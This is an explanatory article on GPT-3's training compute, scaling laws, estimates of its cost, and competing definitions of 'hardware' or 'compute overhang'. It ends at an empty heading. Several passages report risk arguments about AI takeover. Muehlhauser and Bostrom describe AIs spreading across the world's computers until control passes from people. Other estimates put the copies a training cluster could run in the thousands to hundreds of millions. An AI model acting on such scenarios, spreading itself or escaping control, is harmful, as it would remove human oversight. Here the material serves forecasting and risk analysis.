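# Hardware and compute overhang arguments after GPT-3

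## GPT-3, training compute and scaling laws

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an American AI company, announced in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, about ten times more than any comparable language model before it. Its design is almost the same as that of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-2, but it performed well enough to start an argument about how much further developers could go. Several writers, some of them worried about the risks of AI, argued that developers could already build far larger models but that nobody had yet tried. They called the unused capacity an "overhang". Judging their argument requires a way to measure the computation used to train a model and some idea of how much extra computation improves it.

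### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The model's parameters determine these probabilities and start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a real text, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely.

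Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can achieve this because human writing is not fully predictable. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.

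*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports the model's perplexity on the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text older than the modern internet. Perplexity converts loss into the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty. GPT-3's perplexity was 20.5, compared with a previous record of 35.8 in the same setting. This corresponds to a fall in loss from about 3.6 to 3.0.

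### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where one FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. For models like GPT-3, it can be calculated from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 operations. The network then has to work backwards from its error to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so another 4. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

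training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered web crawl, with books and Wikipedia added. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Because these numbers are so large, researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's total is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues report the same figure, using a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

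The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, though this typically accounts for less than 10% of the computation in the models that Brown and colleagues compared. It also covers only the training run that produced the released model, not earlier experiments.

Training time also depends on utilisation, the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips deliver, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an earlier study of how much computation AI experiments use, usually assumed 33% utilisation for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. At that rate, a cluster with a nominal speed of 100 petaflop/s would need about 110 days to train GPT-3. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li's technical overview for the cloud computing company Lambda, estimated that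 a single V100, the type of GPU that OpenAI used, would need 355 years at an assumed speed of 28 trillion operations a second.

The same arithmetic puts GPT-3 beside other language models of its time. These are the counts of Brown and colleagues:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 49 |
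| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 382 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 55 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 300 billion | 268 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 |

(T5 comes out lower than the rule would give, because only half of its parameters work on any one token.)

The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times the size of RoBERTa-Large, but the two took nearly the same amount of computation to train. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. OpenAI had by then decided firmly in favour of bigger models, because of measurements that some of its researchers had published four months before GPT-3.

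### The power law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models, varying one thing at a time and recording how the loss changed. The models were transformers, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, and ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, in amounts ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

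The loss fell along a smooth curve in each case, provided that nothing else was holding the model back. With $N$ for parameters, $D$ for training tokens and $C$ for compute, the fitted formulas are:

- $L \propto N^{-0.076}$ when there is ample data;
- $L \propto D^{-0.095}$ when the model is large enough;
- $L \propto C^{-0.050}$ when the developer picks the best model size for the compute available.

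Formulas of this form are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days therefore lowers the loss by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the first step takes 9 extra petaflop/s-days and the second takes 9,000. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute.

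Under this law, the returns to extra operations diminish steeply, but each doubling of compute brings the same proportional improvement. How encouraging that is depends on how easily compute can be multiplied. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the upper end of the range they tested, which for some trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that the details of a network's design had little effect on its loss. With the number of parameters held fixed, changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A developer could therefore lower the loss through scale alone, without waiting for a better architecture.

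Kaplan and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in compute was best used to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text, ending training well before the loss stopped falling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, since the exponents show loss falling faster with data than with parameters. The reason is that a larger model reaches a given loss on less text. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. GPT-3's design followed this advice, but work published in 2022 revised it.

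Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the form of the curves they had fitted to their experiments, which made it hard to know where to trust them. They calculated that the trends would have to break down at some larger scale. They also did not know whether a lower loss would make a model better at anything people wanted it to do.

### What GPT-3 added

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations from the predicted curve.

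More surprisingly, GPT-3 could often translate or answer questions from only a handful of examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. Until then, the usual way to make a language model do such tasks was fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of examples of a single task. If the prompt listed a few English phrases with their French translations and then an English phrase alone, GPT-3 would continue with the French, without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model could read at once.

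In LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues used, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires understanding the whole passage. Sceptics of scaling had cited LAMBADA as evidence because doubling model size between two recent record holders had improved results by only 1.5%. The previous record was 68.0%, and GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with examples that presented the task as filling in a blank. The same examples lowered the smallest of the eight models' score by almost 20%, so the ability to use a prompt seems to have come with size. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over 42 benchmarks, where few-shot scores rose faster than scores without examples as models grew.

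A bug in OpenAI's filtering left some test questions in the training text, which is a reason to be careful with these scores. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues scored the model again on only the questions that showed no overlap. The LAMBADA score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%, and scores on most other tests also changed little.

The gains were uneven, however. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9% when given examples, against 44.5% for the best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing would give about 33%. Li points out that it added two-digit numbers perfectly but got fewer than 10% of five-digit sums right. The scaling law forecast the average error in predicting text well, but it did not predict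 which abilities would appear as that error fell further.

### The growth of the largest training runs

GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days was less of a leap than its parameter count suggests. A 2018 OpenAI study had tracked the computation behind prominent AI results from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of the British laboratory DeepMind. AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, trained for under a week on two consumer graphics cards and used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Between the two systems, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the pattern in which chips double in capability about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

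OpenAI counted each system's operations from published descriptions where it could and estimated them from chip time where it could not. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. The choice of systems is a weaker point, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The trend therefore describes the most ambitious projects and is little evidence about ordinary research.

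Better chips explain only part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the computation a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs. Rising spending made up the difference, so the trend could continue only as long as someone was willing to keep spending more.

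By 2020 the growth in training compute may already have been slowing. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent essayist Gwern Branwen added GPT-3 to OpenAI's chart and noted that it had used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI had put at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. At the rate of about ten times a year given in OpenAI's study, compute would have grown a hundredfold in the two years between that study and GPT-3. *AI and Compute*, a later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 network, a ratio consistent with GPT-3, and suggests that a slowdown might have begun.

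Branwen had thought that the scaling curves were already starting to bend in the models before GPT-3, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 changed his mind. Much of the later discussion was on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2020, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones posted *Are We in an AI Overhang?* there, asking whether systems far more powerful than GPT-3 could already be built.

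## What "overhang" meant before and after GPT-3

For about ten years before Jones used "overhang" in a title, writers on the future of AI had used "hardware overhang" and "computing overhang" to mean a surplus of computers without a program clever enough to use them. Jones was mainly concerned with a surplus of money. The two senses are easy to confuse because both describe unused capacity that could produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. It helps to ask what is unused in each case, what would bring it into use, and what would jump as a result.

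### Computers waiting for software

The idea of overhang predates the term. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the computing speed needed to do the work of a human brain. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions a second) to match a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he arrived at 100 million MIPS. The figure is rough because it assumes the rest of the brain does as much work for its size as the retina.

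The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the mark within ten years. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because scientists needed these $20 million machines for physical simulations. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote, meaning a price of about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

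According to Moravec, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding did not keep up with the growing number of research groups. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and recognise speech. Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes this history as a hardware overhang. The overhang was computing power that existed but was used for other work until falling prices made it available to AI.

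Later writers put more weight on missing software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) examined the common forecast that processors as powerful as the brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that AI with human abilities would follow within about twenty years. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), summarised their reply that people could have cheap hardware without knowing how to write the software. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year could probably not match 1,000 people working for ten.

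What happens when human-level AI arrives would then depend on whether hardware or software came last. If hardware comes last, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little to run a second. The number of AIs can grow only as fast as the supply of computers. If software comes last, hardware will have kept improving after it was good enough. Suppose the software is twenty years late, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two years in the meantime. The money that would once have run one AI now runs about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or a single AI at a much higher speed.

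Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He and Shulman concluded that pessimists about software should expect AI to come late and suddenly and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual arrival. A sudden arrival worried them because it would leave little time to make the AIs docile and would reward whoever moved first at the expense of safety.

Their argument treats hardware and software as separate, though one can partly replace the other. Sandberg's own examples include chess and text processing, where faster machines improved results. If extra hardware lets developers succeed with cruder software, they will succeed sooner and with less spare hardware than the twenty-year example suggests.

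The phrase spread among people concerned about the risks of AI. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave two reasons why control might pass abruptly from people to machines. One was AI that improves its own design. The other was computing overhang: once the software existed, AIs could spread across the world's computers until they outnumbered people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, used "hardware overhang" in discussing how quickly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a page from an online reading group on the book, argued that an overhang gives only a one-off boost and that developers had probably used this one up already.

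The clearest definition of the older sense is in *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. There is an overhang if "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time developers have the software. If the software instead comes while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI starts out rare, according to AI Impacts.

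In this runtime sense, the overhang is any hardware that its owners could divert to AI. Once the software is finished, it can run on that hardware. The number of AIs at work, or their speed, then jumps even if no single AI becomes cleverer.

### Money waiting for a reason

Jones took the term "hardware overhang" from another LessWrong post about GPT models and redefined it. For Jones, an overhang exists when people have for some time been able to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) but have not done so because nobody has realised that they can. On this account, developers already have the software they need, since they could enlarge GPT-3's existing design, and the hardware need not be idle. Jones mostly counted the money that large technology firms could spend on a bigger training run. Executives would release this money after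 seeing from GPT-3 what it could buy, and the next models would be far more capable than anyone expected.

Under Jones's definition, an overhang exists only if transformative AI is within reach. Jones made a weaker claim about 2020, that developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3, and thought it plausible but not certain that such a system would outperform people across much of the economy. There can be room for a much larger training run even if that run disappoints. "Spending overhang" is the better name for that room because it doesn't imply that the money would produce transformative AI.

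Branwen used "hardware overhang" in much the same way, to ask what people could do with existing hardware and budgets but did not know or care to try. Branwen also thought that the world could have trained GPT-3 decades earlier with its computers and scientific budgets. Moravec's figures make this doubtful for 1998. If each instruction counts as one FLOP, a supercomputer running at 3 million MIPS would have needed about 3,300 years to train GPT-3. To finish within a year, someone would have had to buy 3,300 such machines at $20 million each, or $66 billion, and find a way to connect them. A claim about a spending overhang therefore needs a date, since a model that is unaffordable to train in one decade can become affordable two decades later.

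### How one training run pays for thousands of copies

Branwen also described an overhang that arises because training a neural network takes many orders of magnitude more compute than running it once. Whoever has just finished training a model therefore already has the hardware to run thousands of copies.

GPT-3 shows the size of the effect. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token in training. For GPT-3 that makes 350 billion operations for each token it writes. Suppose that OpenAI had spread the training evenly over 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. Its cluster would have delivered

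3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

Set to generating text instead, the same cluster could produce

1.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 350,000 tokens a second.

That is enough to run about 35,000 copies of GPT-3, each writing 10 tokens a second. This is about 450 words a minute, much faster than people talk.

The size of the model has no effect on the result. Training costs $6ND$ operations and each new token costs $2N$, so the compute that trained a model will always generate $3D$ tokens, three times the length of the training text. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens. If training lasted $T$ seconds and each copy writes $r$ tokens a second, then

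$$\text{copies} = \frac{3D}{rT}$$

The more text a model is trained on in a given time, the more copies of it the training cluster can run afterwards. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a hundredfold increase in compute means training on about four times as much text. A cluster that completed such a training run in 30 days could then run about 140,000 copies of the model.

These numbers depend on some generous assumptions. Thirty days is a convenient choice, and a cluster that took 110 days to train GPT-3 could run only about 9,500 copies. The calculation also assumes equal utilisation in training and in use. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, especially when they serve few users at once. If utilisation in use were a tenth of that in training, the cluster could run 3,500 copies instead of 35,000. Processing each user's prompt would take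 further compute, which the calculation leaves out.

Estimates for more powerful systems are much higher. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, considers the first AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. It estimates that the computing power used to train this AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. GPT-3's training compute could run only about 2,850 copies for a year at 10 tokens a second. The larger estimate thus depends on a system that takes far more compute to train, relative to the compute needed to run it, than GPT-3 did.

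This changes Shulman and Sandberg's argument, in which they expected spare copies only if software was the last requirement to be met. With a trained network, the developer can run spare copies even if hardware came last, because it needed the cluster for training and still has it afterwards, unless the next training run takes it over. Developers who use up a spending overhang by building larger clusters therefore create a runtime overhang. How much the copies matter depends on what the model can do. The 35,000 copies of GPT-3 could write an enormous amount of text, but none could reliably add five-digit numbers.

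### Better methods and enforced waits

A better algorithm can also release unused capacity. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, defines the term as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its main example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 43,000. One benchmark is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows how much performance a poor algorithm can waste. The entry also raises the possibility of AIs copying themselves onto countless computers, so it mixes this method sense with the runtime sense.

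A method overhang is the extra performance that developers could get from the compute they already use with a better method. When they adopt one, performance jumps without any increase in compute. Research published in 2022 found this kind of overhang in how developers were training models like GPT-3.

Finding the better method may take a lot of compute. Branwen gives the example of OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI changed the system's design and training many times, then trained a new version from scratch with the final setup. The new version needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the finished original. But OpenAI could not have started with the final setup, because it learned how to build that setup from the first, wasteful attempt.

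The remaining sense comes from debates about halting or slowing AI development. If developers stop training larger models for a few years, chip makers may keep producing better chips and researchers may keep improving their methods. When the pause ended, developers could use this accumulated capacity, and their first training runs would be much larger than the last ones before the pause. If chips double in capability every two years, after four years the same number of chips could do four times as much training, even without growth in budgets. Sandberg had considered deliberately slowing Moore's law to prevent a surplus from building up, but he doubted that anyone would want to.

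| Sense | What is in stock | What releases it | What jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime overhang | Hardware that could run powerful AI | Finished software or a finished training run | The number or speed of AIs at work |
| Spending overhang | Money that developers could put into training | A belief that larger models are worth the cost | The size of the largest training runs |
| Method overhang | Performance that current methods fail to get from compute | A better algorithm or training method | What the same compute achieves |
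| Pause overhang | Chips, money and methods that build up during a pause | The end of the pause | The size of the first runs afterwards |

### Old chess computers, missing chips and new algorithms

A month after Jones's post, another LessWrong contributor, hippke, tried to measure an overhang in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As hippke explains in *Measuring hardware overhang*, Deep Blue's algorithms were simple by modern standards, and its strength came from 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. hippke wanted to know how slow a computer could be and still play that well with modern software.

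The modern software was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs, which search through possible moves without a neural network. hippke imitated older machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish searched in each game, since a slower processor examines fewer positions in the same thinking time. hippke then simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself, along with some older programs for calibration.

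A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one conceded. The chess engine Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke reports that it still rated about 3,000 on the equivalent of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common home computer in 1997. It fell to Kasparov's 1997 rating, a little above 2,800, only on the equivalent of a 100 MHz 486, a chip available in 1994. hippke concluded that better algorithms had been worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

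This is a method overhang, although hippke called it a hardware overhang. IBM was already willing to pay for a very large machine, but it lacked a better program. If someone had written Stockfish in 1994, a runtime overhang would have followed at once, because anyone with the right home computer could have run a copy as strong as Kasparov.

It is harder to say whether anyone could have written Stockfish 8 then. Programmers developed it on much faster machines, and hippke measured only the computing power needed to run it. hippke also left the computer's memory unchanged, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines. But a better program might need even less hardware, so the test doesn't set an upper limit on the overhang. hippke expected future algorithms to gain another two or three orders of magnitude on today's hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* also reports that chess programs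 that use neural networks did worse on slow hardware than Stockfish did. This is a reason not to apply the chess figure to language models.

A firm that has a billion dollars for training but cannot buy chips is harder to classify. It has the money Jones was counting, and may be convinced that a larger model is worth building. But if suppliers need two years to deliver, it has no spending overhang this year, because a spending overhang consists of training that money can buy within the period under discussion. Other firms may own plenty of suitable chips. Under AI Impacts' definition, those chips still count towards a runtime overhang, since their owners could divert them to a powerful AI once it existed. The first firm cannot use them for training unless the owners sell or rent them.

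A better algorithm on unchanged hardware affects different overhangs depending on what it improves. If it trains a stronger model with the same compute, it releases a method overhang. If it only cuts the compute needed to run a finished model to a tenth, the cluster that could run 35,000 copies of GPT-3 can now run 350,000, so the runtime overhang grows even though each copy is no more capable. Gains from spending and from better methods can also multiply. A developer who spends ten times as much on a training method that is ten times as efficient gets the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in compute. Describing this as a hundredfold spending overhang would wrongly include the gain from the better method.

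### Attempts to repair the word

In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, recommended that people avoid the term or define it every time, because its meaning had become confused. Its author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and received several answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argued that this concept is useless unless someone specifies the training methods, since developers with arbitrarily good methods could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. It added that, for forecasting, the world's total supply of hardware matters less than how much a laboratory uses and could use if it wanted to.

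If "overhang" had to have one meaning, the author preferred the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition covers spending overhangs and pause overhangs, and the word "quickly" excludes cases where a firm cannot buy chips. It doesn't cover the older runtime sense.

The comments below the post show how far usage had spread. One commenter listed seven uses of the term, including the difference between the cost of building an AI and the cost of running it, and the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage could make a breakthrough. Another defended part of what the author had dismissed, arguing that one or a few easy insights might be enough for someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, with much less compute than the largest existing training runs. The commenter admitted that nobody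 could say how long such insights would take, but thought the possibility mattered for strategy.

A further comment proposed splitting the term at the arrival of AGI. Bostrom had discussed the speed of "takeoff", the rapid progress that might follow AGI, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano had introduced the idea that takeoff begins earlier. There would be a pre-AGI overhang to the degree that developers could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before they had scaled their training runs to the largest attainable size. Current algorithms might already be good enough, given more compute but less than a Manhattan Project's worth of effort, or they might still need insights that are close at hand. A post-AGI overhang would be how much more intelligence a better design could get from the same compute used to train the first AGI. The commenter had first described this as a gap between two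 amounts of compute, but corrected it when a reader asked what the second amount was.

The proposal makes clear when an overhang matters, but it does not separate the different kinds of overhang. The pre-AGI overhang is a spending overhang if current algorithms are good enough, and a method overhang if they need a new insight. The post-AGI overhang is also a method overhang, with AIs helping to look for the better method. Neither category covers the original worry, which was the sudden arrival of many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argued that the hardware used to train an AGI could run a million or more instances of it at once. The post went back to the AI Impacts definition, which devrandom believed was closest to the original use.

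## What GPT-3 cost and what it was compared with

A spending overhang existed in 2020 only if GPT-3 cost far less than somebody could have paid for a larger model. Most people who argued that there was an overhang put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million. Brown and colleagues had published the amount of computation but no price, so outsiders estimated the figure by guessing what an hour on a chip had cost OpenAI.

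### A rental price for 355 chip-years

The best-known estimate is the one that Li made for Lambda in June 2020. It puts a price on the 355 years that a single V100 chip would need at 28 trillion operations a second (28 teraflop/s):

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 355 years

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 an hour ≈ $4.66 million

Li put the cost at $4.6 million. For the speed, Li doubled the V100's theoretical 14 teraflop/s for 32-bit numbers to get 28 teraflop/s for 16-bit numbers, which take half the space. The chip also has circuits for multiplying matrices at a theoretical 112 teraflop/s, but Li did not expect real training to come close to that. Li's figure was close to the 26 teraflop/s implied by OpenAI's reported utilisation, which was about 21% of a peak of 125 teraflop/s (the peak varies with the version of the chip).

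The price is a weaker point, since the $1.50 was Lambda's own hourly charge for a V100, which it advertised as the lowest on the market. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 on one rented V100 for 355 years, or on 355 separate ones for a year. The model's parameters fill 700 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and a V100 holds at most 32, so just storing the model takes at least 22 chips with fast connections between them. OpenAI used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, on terms that neither company has made public.

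The $4.6 million figure is what a hypothetical customer would have paid Lambda, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI paid. A customer paying $3 an hour would have spent $9.3 million. A large customer with a negotiated discount might have spent far less. Branwen pointed this out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which put the cost at about $5 million based on Li's estimate.

### Estimates from the price of the chips

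Jones also estimated GPT-3's cost at $5 million, but worked from the cost of buying chips. A V100 cost about $10,000 and delivered about 30 teraflop/s, so 33 of them made up one petaflop/s. Depreciated over a year, they cost roughly $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would have cost $3.6 million, so Jones's $5 million was a somewhat high estimate.

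Jones thought that the price could in principle fall as low as $25 per petaflop/s-day. An RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers, cost about $1,000 and had a theoretical speed of 125 teraflop/s, so eight of them would do the work of the 33 V100s. GPT-3 would then have cost about $91,000. Jones didn't believe this figure and kept $25 only as a lower bound, strongly suspecting that other bottlenecks got in the way, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. The calculation assumes that every card runs at its theoretical peak all year, and it leaves out the cost of everything the cards plug into. A model spread over many chips also needs them to exchange data quickly, and data-centre chips cost more partly because their makers design them to do this, according to *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute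 that tracks AI progress.

Epoch AI estimated the hardware cost of GPT-3's final training run at $1.1 million based on the price of the V100, or $700,000 based on the average trend in GPU prices. Both figures assume that chips last two years and run at 35% of their peak speed. Electricity adds about $167,000, for 1,287 megawatt-hours at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Different assumptions about the price and speed of the hardware account for nearly all of the gap between Epoch AI's $1.1 million estimate and Li's $4.6 million. Renting a V100 from Lambda for two years would have cost $26,280, about 2.6 times the $10,000 purchase price. Epoch AI's assumed utilisation of 35% gives 44 teraflop/s, about 1.6 times the speed Li assumed. Together, these differences make a factor of about 4. Besides profit, the rental price has to cover servers, cables, electricity and maintenance. At 21% utilisation,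 Epoch AI's figure would rise to about $1.8 million. Epoch AI warned that its estimates could be several times too high or too low.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful estimate. It adds the cost of servers and networking, which roughly doubles the price of each V100, and bases each model's cost on the value the hardware lost while in use, at about 28% a year. The estimate for GPT-3 is $4 million, but this covers all the computing during development, including experiments. Pricing final training runs at cloud rental rates instead gave results about twice as high on average.

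| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Final run, rented from Lambda | $4.6 million |
| Jones | Final run, with chips written off over a year | $5 million |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Final run at list prices | About $5 million |
| Epoch AI | Final run's share of the chips' purchase price | $0.7 million or $1.1 million |
| Cottier and colleagues | Hardware for the whole of development | $4 million |

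These figures apply to GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it, and copying the model soon became cheaper. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta used Nvidia's newer A100 chip, which has a peak of 312 teraflop/s, and reported 47% utilisation. Each chip delivered about 147 teraflop/s, compared with 26 for OpenAI's V100s. At those speeds, training GPT-3 would take 68 chip-years instead of about 380, and cloud providers were by then charging similar hourly prices for the two chips. The A100 also had up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model fitted onto fewer chips. Developers could also download free software for dividing a large model among chips.

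### Experiments, staff and the cluster

The final training run is only part of what a model costs. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 have 24.9 billion parameters in total and trained on the same amount of text, so they added about 14% to the compute. OpenAI presumably also had trial runs and failures that nobody outside the company can count. Cottier and colleagues estimated from what is known about GPT-3 and similar projects that all of development takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. For GPT-3, that would cost $5.5 million to $18 million at Lambda's prices.

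*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), an overview that AI21 Labs published shortly before GPT-3 came out, implies a higher ratio of project cost to the cost of a single run. It put one run of T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model, at well above $1.3 million and the entire project at perhaps $10 million, both at list prices. Applying the same ratio to GPT-3 gives about $35 million. But the T5 estimate assumes two or three full-size runs and hundreds of smaller ones, while Branwen believed that OpenAI had needed only one full-size run because of its earlier research on scaling. That research also cost money, but it is hard to say how much of it to count toward GPT-3, since later models benefited too.

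Jones guessed from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI that labour had cost another $10 million. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 a year for one employee, including equity. At that rate, $10 million would have paid the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors to work on it full-time for almost a year, but they assumed that a typical contributor gave a project about a fifth of their time. Across the four models they studied, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost and staff 29–49%. If GPT-3 fell within those ranges, its staff cost $2 million to $4 million and the whole project $6 million to $9 million. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that their pay figures might not suit OpenAI in its early years, when its equity was hard to value.

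Buying the cluster would have cost much more. At Li's speed, a developer would need about 1,200 V100s to train GPT-3 in 110 days, or 4,300 to train it in 30. At Jones's price of $10,000 a chip, plus Cottier and colleagues' allowance for servers and networking, the smaller cluster would have cost about $25 million and the larger one about $90 million. Most of this isn't a cost of GPT-3, because the owner could go on using the machines or rent them out, but someone has to pay it before training starts. Across the models in their study, Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware was 10 to 100 times the value used up in the final training run. A firm with neither a cluster nor a partner that owns one therefore faces a bill much larger than $5 million.

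### The bug that OpenAI did not fix

The GPT-3 paper contains one piece of evidence about how much the cost of training mattered to OpenAI. A filtering bug had left test questions in GPT-3's training text, and Brown and colleagues wrote that because of the cost "it was not feasible to retrain the model."

The decision not to retrain GPT-3 is only limited evidence that the cost mattered to OpenAI. The bug cast doubt on the test scores more than on the model itself, and rescoring GPT-3 without the affected questions was much cheaper than a second run, which would have added little beyond cleaner numbers. A second run would also have tied up more than a thousand chips for months, so OpenAI may have been shorter of machine time than of cash. Still, a laboratory that regarded $5 million as a small sum would probably have found a way to repeat its most important experiment of the year. OpenAI was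 unwilling to pay for a second run at the same size, even though it had more faith in scaling than its rivals.

### Technology firms, Waymo and the Manhattan Project

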